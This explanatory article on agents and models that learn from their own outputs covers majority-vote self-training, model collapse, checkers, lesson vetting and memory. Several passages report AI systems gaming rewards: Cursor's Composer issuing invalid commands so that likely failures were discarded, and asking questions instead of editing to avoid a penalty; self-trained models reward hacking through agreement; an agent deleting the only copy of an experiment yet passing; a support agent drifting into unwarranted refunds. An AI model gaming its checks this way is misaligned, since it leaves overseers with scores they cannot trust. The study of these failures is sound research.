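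The grader in *ReasoningBank* was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. To see whether these errors mattered, the researchers replaced its labels with the true ones and then flipped some of them at random. Success rates were similar for any accuracy between 70% and 90%, and highest with perfect labels. The researchers conclude that the system is robust to grading errors.

But random flips are the least harmful kind of grading error, because they are unrelated to the agent's own mistakes. Suppose 30% of attempts are wrong. A grader that is right 70% of the time because of random flips approves 70% of correct attempts ($t = 0.7$) and 30% of wrong ones ($k = 0.3$), which cuts the share of errors among approved attempts to about 16%. A grader that approves everything is also right 70% of the time, but it leaves the share at 30%. The robustness test covers graders with random errors.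 A grader that misreads the shop's price column for the same reason as the agent is closer to one that approves everything, at least on electronics, and neither its overall accuracy nor a test with random flips would reveal this.

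## What happens when a model updates its weights from its own outputs?

An agent that keeps its experience as text has to find the right text and apply it every time. Training the experience into the weights removes that step, and some researchers think models need this training to learn as people do. But it can damage abilities the model already had, or build an error into the weights.

### Do models need to update their weights?

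In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that it would last for years. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Patel gave one of his reasons in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies put great effort into building training environments and collecting expert examples, and he infers that their models "still lack the critical core of learning". A person can learn to operate a robot remotely with very little training, whereas robot developers have to collect data in a thousand homes. The inference isn't conclusive, since a company might also pay for training environments if its models could learn on the job, but only slowly.

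Others expected continual learning to be easier to solve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that it "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Some thought it didn't need a separate solution. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that larger systems would end up with something indistinguishable from human learning, and *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make agents "quite useful" continual learners over 2026 and 2027.

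Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed a different design in March 2026. As described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, it has three parts. System A learns by observing and predicting, as language models do in training. System B learns by acting and seeing the results. System M controls what the agent pays attention to, when it explores and which of the other two systems should be learning. Engineers make these decisions today. Each agent would learn throughout its life under a fixed System M, while an evolutionary process would improve System M over millions of simulated lives. This is a research programme, not a working system, and the researchers acknowledge that it would need much faster simulators and new ways to test learning.

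By late November 2026, Douglas's prediction had not come true for weights. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) still described fixed weights after deployment as the norm. Cursor's retraining is an exception, but it pools the reactions of many users. Whether the prediction came true for notes and context depends on what counts as satisfying. Agents had begun to improve with practice at Epoch AI's board game, but the best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) notes that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

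The most literal attempt at self-updating came that same month. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint in which a model with 27 billion weights received graded answers to practice maths problems and edited its own weights directly, without the usual training tools. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but another raised it by only half a point, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can build on its earlier edits.

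### Forgetting is different from learning something false

Models forget because they use the same weights for many tasks. Suppose a tiny model has two weights and computes

$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). Someone then trains it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new question right but answers 4 to the old one. Training on both questions together would have found the weights 3 and −1, which answer both correctly, but training on the new question alone includes no penalty for getting the old one wrong.

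Training a model on new material can damage what it learned before. Researchers first saw this in toy models more than 35 years ago, according to the publication Transformer, and it still affects large ones. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists studies in which successive rounds of training on new instructions damaged models' reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of particular fields. One common remedy is to mix old training data with the new. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. According to Transformer, this works for small changes but not for large ones.

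In the two-weight example, both training answers were correct, so the model forgot something without learning anything false. A model can also learn something false without forgetting anything. If the shop trains its agent on the March report, the agent may wrongly learn that electronics prices are in dollars while remaining just as good at arithmetic and French. Tests of old abilities, which detect forgetting, will not detect this error. A training method that preserves whatever a model has learned will also preserve its errors.

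### Learning from a copy with better information

One way to reduce forgetting is to train the model on its own answers instead of somebody else's. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, do this by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher has an expert's answer to the current question in its context, and the student has only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The basic objective is to minimise

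$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ is the expert's answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. (In practice the researchers got better results by measuring this distance in the other direction.)

The method depends on in-context learning because the teacher has to use the example to produce a good answer of its own. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B was right 42% of the time by itself and 100% with an expert's answer in its context. Smaller changes to a model tend to cause less forgetting, and the teacher stayed close to the original model, at a distance of 0.68 compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the experts directly.

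Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills in turn: using tools, answering science questions and medical reasoning. With ordinary imitation, each skill deteriorated when training moved on to the next. With self-distillation the model kept all three, and its general abilities showed no significant decline. The researchers also taught models about natural disasters from 2025, which were too recent for the original training data:

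| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Direct questions, nothing false | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct article placed in the context | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025 without naming a disaster. Self-distillation did nearly as well as giving the model the correct article, but that comparison assumes the software always finds the article.

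The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary imitation and takes about four times as long. On science questions, it beat imitation by four points with a 7-billion-weight model and by seven with a 14-billion-weight model. It did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-weight model, whose in-context learning was too weak to make it a good teacher. Student models also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" and used them when they had been given no text. Training on a model's own answers does not always prevent forgetting, since *iSDFT* (2026) cites a study of continual training in which forgetting increased.

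The bigger limitation for an agent that learns from unchecked experience is that the method requires expert examples. Shenfeld and colleagues leave noisy examples and user conversations to future work. If the teacher were given the March report as its example, it would presumably write "dollars", and the student would learn to do the same.

A related method, described in a November 2026 report by Inc. Russia, uses another language model to write news articles, questions and answers about invented events, then trains models on them. Gemma 3 reached 79.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 53.7% with an existing one. But the trained models were sometimes worse at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking them up in a database worked better.

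### Using the most common answer as a reward

A model can also train without expert examples or known answers. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers the same question many times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. Training then makes the model more likely to give that answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (*TTRL*, 2025) sampled 64 answers to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them.

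This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it lost 1.4 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The trained models were often more accurate than a majority vote among the original model's answers, so they had done more than learn to reproduce that vote. As a model improved, its later votes improved too. On one maths test, the gains nearly matched those from training with the correct answers.

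The models practised on the test questions, without the answers, so these scores don't measure performance on unseen questions. But a model trained on one test also improved on the others, which suggests it learned something more general.

Some of what the model learned may have been how to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems on MATH-500 but 32.5% of those in the second-hardest group, which is odd if its main problem was mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems rose to 71.2%. The model had probably been rambling, or failing to present answers that the software could read. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, so a rising score doesn't prove that the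 votes taught the model much mathematics.

### When the majority is wrong

Consider a question with two possible answers, and suppose that a model gives the right one with probability $p$. It answers three times, and at least two of the answers are right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If training makes the model exactly as accurate as this vote, its accuracy on a question it gets right 60% of the time rises to $3(0.6)^2 - 2(0.6)^3 = 64.8\%$ after one round and 71.6% after two. On a question it gets right 40% of the time, its accuracy falls to 35.2% and then to 28.4%. In both cases, training strengthens whichever answer was already more common.

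The average score can hide this. Suppose 70% of the questions start at 60% and the rest start at 40%:

| Round | Questions that start at 60% | Questions that start at 40% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 56% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% | 59% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | 66% |

The model becomes almost certain of the wrong answer on three questions out of ten, so its average will never get above 70%, even though the last column shows steady improvement. In the odds model used earlier for self-grading, these are the questions on which the grader favours errors.

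Sampling more answers doesn't help when the model is usually wrong. With 63 answers instead of three, the vote is right about 95% of the time on a question the model initially gets right 60% of the time, but about 5% of the time on one that starts at 40%. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove the general result. They split the vote's errors into random sampling error, which shrinks quickly as the number of answers grows, and bias in the model's most common answer, which doesn't shrink. Software generally can't detect this bias without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one. The researchers' training method, which makes smaller adjustments when the vote is close, addresses only the sampling error. It matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

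Real questions often have many possible answers, so the right answer can win the vote without a majority, unlike in the two-answer case. For example, it wins with 20% of the votes if no wrong answer gets more than 10%. This probably helped on AIME, where the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them.

Zuo and colleagues' further explanation is that rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. Most of the other wrong answers differ from the one the vote picked, so they correctly get no reward. The researchers call this a "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

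That 92% figure makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question. One is right, two agree on the same wrong number, and the other seven are wrong and all different. The majority vote picks the wrong number. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but the wrong number gets all the positive reward and the right answer gets none, so training pushes the model towards the error on that question. The model might still learn something useful for other questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning, but the 92% figure doesn't explain how.

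Scattered errors are also the least worrying kind. In the shop, an agent that makes a mistake adding up a column could get any of thousands of totals, so no single wrong total is likely to win a vote. But whenever the agent misreads the unit and adds correctly, it gets 1,284,500. If that happens in six attempts out of ten, that total wins the vote, and training makes the misreading more common.

### Early gains and later collapse

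In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model trained on its own majority votes improved at first, but with longer training its accuracy on separate test questions fell sharply while the reward it gave itself jumped. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Because the vote rewards agreement, a model that gives the same answer every time gets the full reward whether or not the answer is right, and it then has no incentive to change.

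Other researchers have seen the same pattern. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes "early success, later collapse" in methods that reward a model with its own signals. It attributes both the success and the collapse to sharpening, in which training makes the model favour its preferred answers even more. Sharpening helps as long as those answers are mostly right. The paper reports that small datasets prevent the collapse, which may help explain why TTRL looked stable, since Zuo and colleagues trained on individual tests with at most a few hundred questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same failure on a single question, where a popular wrong answer earns the reward and its share of the vote grows with each round.

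Developers who watch only the reward can easily miss such a collapse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a rising internal reward can hide several kinds of failure. Measuring accuracy on questions with known answers would reveal these failures, but the method is attractive mainly because it doesn't need known answers.

### Model collapse and the value of old data

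A model can also deteriorate without rewards or votes. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. They called the resulting deterioration "model collapse". Rare material disappeared first, and the output later became narrow and repetitive.

Chance alone can make rare words disappear when a model trains on its own outputs. Suppose 1% of the words in a text are "thimble", and a model learns word frequencies from 100 words sampled at random. The sample will not contain "thimble" 37% of the time. A model trained on such a sample never writes the word, so later generations trained only on its outputs can't learn it. Over many generations, more and more rare words are lost this way, but common words hardly ever are.

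The result attracted a lot of attention because the web was filling up with AI-generated text. But in the experiment, each generation's output replaced most or all of the earlier data, while developers usually keep their old data. Even in the original study, keeping a tenth of the human text in each round prevented most of the damage.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse doesn't happen if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data. They proved this for a simple statistical model, linear regression. When each generation replaces the data, its test error grows in proportion to the number of generations $n$. When the data accumulate, the error is at most proportional to

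$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten generations, the first approach has ten times the original error, and the second has at most about 1.55 times. In the second approach, each new batch adds less error because it makes up a smaller share of the total data. The paper's experiments with language models and image models followed the same pattern.

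This answers the original worry well, but only for random errors, which average out as the dataset grows. The shop's agent makes the same error about dollars every time. Even if the shop keeps all the original books and web pages when it adds the agent's reports to the training data, nothing in the old data will contradict those reports.

The self-training studies of 2025 and 2026 report a failure that keeping old data may not prevent. Majority voting removes minority answers by design, including correct ones, whereas model collapse loses rare outputs by chance. Keeping the original questions doesn't help, because they come without answers. A developer would have to keep and use some data with known answers.

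### Training on lessons, round after round

*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could repeatedly turn lessons from its attempts into changes in its weights. The agent answered questions by searching the web, and a language model summarised its attempts as lessons. A copy of the agent with the lessons in its context then taught a student without them, much as in Shenfeld and colleagues' method. The student became the agent for the next round.

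The usual method, in which the teacher comments on the student's own attempts, improved Qwen3-4B after one round but then made it worse. In some versions, the model ended up below its starting level. Most earlier studies stopped after one round, so they would have reported a success.

Chen and colleagues looked at three choices that affected the decline. The first was how general the lessons were. Lessons about specific attempts helped only briefly, which isn't surprising, since 94% of those sampled contained names or phrases from a particular question and 74% contained a web address. General principles helped for longer. Training on a lesson lets its details affect every later answer, whereas agents that read records when they need them can ignore the details. This difference may explain why agents in the earlier finding did best with unprocessed records.

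The timing of the lessons also mattered. When the teacher was given the same lessons throughout a task, it had advice about when to stop and answer from the first step. By the third round, students trained this way answered without searching in 64% of cases. This never happened when the software selected lessons to suit each step. When Qwen wrote and selected its own lessons, step-by-step selection also raised accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information on websites, from 23.2% to 31.2% after one round.

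Finally, the results depended on whose attempts the student learned from. A teacher that comments on the student's attempt has to start from the situation the student has reached, which the lessons may not cover. After one round of this training, students took an average of 21.9 turns per task, compared with 4.5 for the teacher and 2.5 for the original model. In the alternative method, the teacher did the whole task itself, and the student learned only from the teacher's successful attempts. With general lessons, step-by-step selection and whole attempts by the teacher, the agents kept their gains over several rounds and could still use new lessons.

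Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found that students in their test learned more from corrections to their own answers than from copying the teacher's. The difference may be due to the tasks. Choosing a software tool takes one short answer, and the teacher has an expert's solution to that exact question. In a long web search, the student can get badly lost, and a teacher with only general advice may not know how to recover, as the expert in the imitation-learning method DAgger must.

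The remedy also relies on help from outside the agent. Keeping only successful attempts requires a way to judge success, and the questions came from datasets with known answers. The other approach had no such filter, so part of the benefit may come from the filter rather than the teacher's complete attempts. In most of the experiments, DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, wrote and selected the lessons. In the main text, the teacher is the Qwen model with lessons in its context, but according to a note at the end, DeepSeek-V4 generated the teacher's attempts. If so, the stable results partly reflect a small model learning from a larger one. They don't show that an agent can keep improving from its own unchecked experience.

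Chen and colleagues also point out that a more stable method can reinforce bad behaviour if the experience it uses is wrong. Their method keeps the agent from losing its abilities, but it does not protect against a general, well-timed lesson that is false.

### Retraining on users' reactions

Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions, so the feedback comes from outside the model, though a reaction is a less reliable sign of success than a test. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported results for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the outcomes. Code that the model had edited was 2.28% more likely to stay in place, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These improvements are modest, and the figures are the developer's own and have no margins of error. Faster responses alone might also have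 pleased users.

Retraining also taught Composer two ways to get a better reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples would then be discarded and wouldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures.

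The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of editing. Asking is often sensible when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and edit. The share of responses with an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

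Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done will notice when the model doesn't help. That is reasonable for broken commands and endless questions, and Cursor's tests before each release also guard against a general decline. But users can only react to mistakes they notice. Code with a hidden fault can stay in place for months, counting towards the 2.28% until somebody finds the fault. Likewise, the shop's manager would have to know that 1.3 million dollars was wrong before her reaction could teach the agent anything.

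## Which checks keep errors from compounding?

Errors build up when an agent stores them, reuses them and then learns from the results. Developers can interrupt this with checks at four points: before the agent keeps an experience, before it adopts a lesson, when it uses the lesson, and after the lesson has done harm. Most of these checks need a source of truth outside the agent.

### Before an experience is kept

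The earliest check filters a model's outputs before the system stores them or trains on them. Model collapse appeared in experiments that trained on generated data without filtering it for quality. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) asked in *Beyond Model Collapse* whether filtering could prevent it.

They first trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers derived from a matrix, and checked whether it produced good answers worth selecting. Its single answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time. The candidate it rated most likely was that close only 19.2% of the time, so the model often produced a good answer but failed to pick it out.

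Their theory covers a simple case in which every example belongs to one of two classes. Let $p$ be the share of generated examples with the wrong label. As in the earlier filtering model, the checker keeps a share $t$ of the right examples and a share $k$ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a model trained on what remains becomes perfectly accurate if

$$p < \frac{1}{1 + k/t}$$

and gets everything wrong if $p$ is above that threshold. The condition amounts to saying that wrong examples must make up less than half of those kept. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%. With $t = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, it rises to 64%. An imperfect checker can therefore be good enough, because it only has to leave the wrong examples outnumbered.

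The eigenvalue experiment supported the general idea. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original number of examples, did worse than the model that generated them. Filtering the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy. The new model beat the old one once the checker rejected a little under half of the wrong answers.

Choosing a checker is harder when no program can verify the answers, and a stronger model isn't necessarily better at checking another model's work. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 summarise news articles, then trained it on the best of its own summaries. When they selected the best by comparing them with human summaries, training on an eighth of the data gave better results than training on the whole set of human summaries. When they used Llama-3 to select them, the results were about the same as with random selection, although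 Llama-3 was better at writing summaries. Llama-2's selections from its own work were more useful than Llama-3's, perhaps because they included more examples that were easy to learn from.

### When the checker is biased

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when a model trains repeatedly on data that a biased checker has approved. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the pattern. Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. It starts at 13, and the checker favours data consistent with a value of 9. Each round of training halves the distance between the model's estimate and 9:

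| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 9.25 | 0.75 |

The model improves for two rounds and then gets worse, even though the checker stays the same. A developer who stopped measuring after the second round would report only the improvement.

Yi and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression. Let $d_n$ be the average squared distance, after $n$ rounds, between the model's estimate and the centre of what the checker accepts. Then

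$$d_n \le \rho^{2n} d_0 + \text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, and the noise disappears if the number of approved examples keeps growing. The true value doesn't appear in the formula at all. A stricter checker brings the model to $\theta_c$ faster but doesn't change where it ends up.

Filtering produces real gains early on because it removes random errors. In the shop, a checker that shares the agent's mistake of reading the price column as dollars could still reject reports with addition errors. The reports would improve at first, but the agent would then settle on correctly added totals in the wrong unit.

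The researchers also tested image models. One started with 500 pictures of handwritten digits and trained for 40 rounds on its own output that a checker had approved. With a checker that had learned from 60,000 real pictures, its images came close in quality to those of a model trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker checkers, the images stopped improving early or got worse. Much of the model's gain therefore came from knowledge the checker already had. Their test with a language model used human summaries to select the data, so it supports filtering but doesn't test the effect of a biased checker. The theory also assumes that each round uses only newly approved data. Keeping some verified data in every round might keep a model closer to the truth.

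### Before a lesson is adopted

An agent can draw a wrong lesson from a correct experience, such as "all prices are in cents" from the manager's March total, and filtering experiences can't prevent this. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat each lesson as a hypothesis and try to refute it before the agent may keep it. They call this falsification-gated self-evolution.

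The agent writes the lesson in a fixed form, which states when it applies, what to do differently, what result to expect and which program can check the result. The software adds the lesson temporarily and compares the agent's work with and without it on 40 tasks. Eight are tasks where the lesson ought to help, chosen to look different from the one that produced it. Sixteen are designed to expose overreach, for example by resembling the original task but requiring different behaviour. The last sixteen are tasks the agent could already solve. The software adopts the lesson only if

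$$G \ge 0.03, \qquad F \le 0.05, \qquad D \le 0.01$$

where $G$ is the average gain on the first set, $F$ is the share of failures on the second, and $D$ is the average damage on the third. In the shop, a question about office chairs in the second set would refute the lesson about cents.

In one run, the software tested 380 lessons and adopted 104. It rejected 101 others that had helped on their intended tasks. Those 101 failed 22.8% of the overreach tests on average, compared with 1.3% for the adopted lessons, and reduced performance about eight times as much on tasks the agent could already solve. A system that kept every lesson that helped on its intended tasks would have stored these 101 along with the 104 sound ones.

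Some risky lessons were useful rules that were too broad. One, from a calendar task, was to edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. It failed 3 of 16 overreach tests, because some requests were for a second event, a cancellation or a change to a reminder. The software narrowed the rule to cases with exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. The failures disappeared, and the rule kept 73% of its original gain (7.6 points instead of 10.4).

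Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. A lesson counts as harmful here if it lowered scores on separate tasks after the software had adopted it:

| Version | Success on WebArena | Adopted lessons that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39.8% | 3.6% |
| No overreach tests | 37.4% | 10.6% |
| No tests on tasks already solved | 38.2% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 4.4% |
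| A language model judges instead of a program | 36.7% | 9.4% |
| No monitoring after adoption | 39.0% | 6.5% |

Replacing the programs with a language model's judgement hurt performance almost as much as removing the overreach tests. The differences in task success are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for the reduced versions. Still, these comparisons are better evidence than the paper's comparisons with other memory systems, many of which ran on different models.

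A lesson that passes the tests may still be unsafe. With 16 overreach tests, a 5% limit allows no failures, since one failure is 6.25%. But a lesson that fails 17% of the time would still pass all 16 about once in 20 tries. The tests also cover only situations anticipated when they were written. A correct lesson about the price column would pass today but become false when the shop changes its database.

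### When the agent uses a lesson

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, collected 355 failures by agents using stored lessons, or memories, on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without them. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each failed run with a successful one and traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a memory the agent had followed. The memory was wrong in 70 of these cases. In 41 the agent used a sound memory outside its scope, in 45 it misread or stretched one, and in 28 it followed a sound memory when a better one was available.

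Of the 184 failures, 114 involved accurate memories. Even a perfect check that each memory was true before it was adopted would have missed them, although stating clearly when each memory applies might have prevented some. The counts are approximate because they depend on how a model interpreted the agents' stated reasoning.

One wrong lesson said that the household chore of looking at an object under a lamp was complete once the object was beside the lit lamp. In the run that produced this lesson, the task continued for several turns after the lamp was on with a pencil beside it, until the agent picked up the pencil. The record of the run showed this, but a later agent saw only the lesson. It switched on a lamp next to a vase, declared the task done and failed.

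The researchers' system, WikiTrace, keeps that evidence available by linking each lesson to the full trajectory of the original run and a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. The agent starts with all the lessons. It is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks a detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run, or when an action fails. In the shop, an agent that followed the link from "prices are in dollars" could find the row with the overpriced cable.

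Across eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked version. Lee and colleagues also measured how often an agent failed a task it had solved in at least two of three earlier runs without memory. The rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with links.

These rates need a baseline because an agent's results vary between runs. When the researchers ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved. Agents with unlinked lessons lost fewer solved tasks than that, so on balance the lessons made them more consistent, and the 6.5% doesn't measure harm caused by memory. Some individual lessons still caused failures, but the links seem to have reduced these. Failures from wrong or out-of-scope memories fell from 26 with the lessons alone to 13 with links.

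The source records may not explain all of the improvement, because only the linked version included an instruction to look things up. Even in runs where agents with links opened no source, they did better than agents with the lessons alone and reported using fewer lessons. Perhaps the instruction made them more selective. Opening a source seemed to matter most after a problem. Agents with links led by 10.4 points in those cases, and by 3.7 points when they looked something up but nothing had gone wrong.

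Linking costs only 17% more per task than using the lessons alone. A link lets the agent check a lesson against its source, but the source may be wrong. If the agent's only record of March were its own summary, the link would lead to the same mistake. The experiment also used a fixed memory built from runs without any memory, so it doesn't test whether links stop errors from building up over many rounds.

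### After harm appears

Some bad lessons will get through, so a system also needs a way to notice them and undo their effects. Tang and colleagues keep a running score for each adopted lesson:

$$u_{\text{new}} = \rho\,u_{\text{old}} + (1-\rho)V$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the agent used the lesson and the result fell short, and 0 if it didn't. When the score passes 0.1, the software stops retrieving the lesson. If $\rho$ were 0.95, three bad results in a row would remove a lesson with a clean record. Without this monitoring, the share of uses that fell short rose from 3.1% to 10.6%. Monitoring can catch a lesson that has gone out of date, which a test before adoption can't do. But it can do so only after some tasks have gone wrong, and only if something detects the failures.

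The software archives a removed lesson with its test results, which helps developers find out why the lesson passed its tests but doesn't repair what it has already affected. Suppose an agent had a bad lesson in its context for 40 reports, drew five new lessons from those reports and used the new lessons in another 60. Deleting the bad lesson leaves five lessons and 100 trajectories that it may have shaped, and the agent can relearn it from those. Even Anti-Persistence keeps the trajectories.

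WikiTrace links each lesson back to the run that produced it. To fully undo a bad lesson, developers also need records of which later runs had it in context and which lessons came from those runs. They can then set the affected runs aside, check them again where possible, and write new lessons from what remains. Restoring a complete copy of the memory from before the error is simpler, but it also discards everything the agent has correctly learned since.

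Weights are harder to repair selectively, because one update mixes the effects of many examples. The practical remedy is to restore an earlier version of the model and retrain it without the affected data, which is possible only if the developer kept the old weights and a record of the data used in each update. These repairs don't reverse actions outside the system, so if the manager has ordered stock because of a wrong report, restoring the agent's memory won't cancel the order.

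### Where outside checks run out

A test can be independent of the agent and still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, one of the sources of tests that Tang and colleagues use, contains 500 real software repairs reviewed by people. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. An agent that learns from such a test may conclude that a correct repair was a mistake. Tests can also accept bad work, as with the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment and still passed.

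A test may also become less reliable as the agent learns. Training reinforces whatever passes, including wrong work, so $k$ can rise even though the test stays the same. Cursor's Composer similarly exploited its reward by issuing invalid commands. A developer who measured a checker's accuracy on an older model's mistakes would need to measure it again on the new model's mistakes.

The checks in this section work best when feedback is quick and repeatable. Suppose the shop's agent converts old invoices to a new format, and a program can compare every field with the original. The agent can test a lesson by converting 40 invoices with and without it, and get the result in minutes. But Tang and colleagues' system can propose three lessons after each task, so learning from one task could take up to 120 tests.

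Now suppose the agent decides how much stock to order for the winter. It may be three months before anyone knows whether an order was too large. By then, at 20 orders a day, the agent will have placed about 1,800, possibly all based on the same bad lesson. A warm winter could also make a good order look bad, and the shop can't repeat the winter without the lesson to compare. The software could test the lesson against past winters, but only if the shop has suitable records and customers still behave in the same way.

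People can review lessons that no program can check, but they only have time for some of them. If an agent writes three lessons after each of 200 tasks a day and each lesson takes five minutes to review carefully, reviewing them all would take 50 hours a day. Reviewing a random 5% would take two and a half hours and show roughly how many lessons are bad, but leave about 95% of the bad ones in place. Reviewers could do more good by starting with the lessons that agents use most often or that affect irreversible decisions.

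## Can unchecked learning weaken an agent's safety behaviour?

Suppose the shop also has an agent that handles complaints. A customer demands a refund for a chair he broke, the agent grants it, and he rates the conversation five stars. The agent writes in its notes that a refund earns a good rating. The note is accurate and the rating came from outside the agent, but if the agent follows the note, it will give refunds the shop doesn't owe.

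Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It ran on Qwen2.5-72B, and only its memory changed. The researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to link refunds with good ratings.

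### A false belief, a poor strategy or a new willingness

An agent could grant that refund for several reasons. It might wrongly believe that the shop takes back broken furniture, which is a factual error. It might offer refunds when a spare part would have pleased the customer just as much for less money, which is a poor strategy. Or it might know that the rules forbid the refund and grant it anyway because that worked last time, which is a change in what it is willing to do. Showing the agent the returns policy should correct the false belief, but may not make the agent less willing to break the rules.

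Experiments often fail to separate experience overriding a model's training from experience changing its strategy. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue that experience can override training, but their clearest result is about strategy. Agents solved maths problems either directly, with 0.2 points deducted, or with a coding tool, with 0.7 deducted. A right answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raises the expected score on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 42 percentage points, compared with 10 percentage points on a hard problem.

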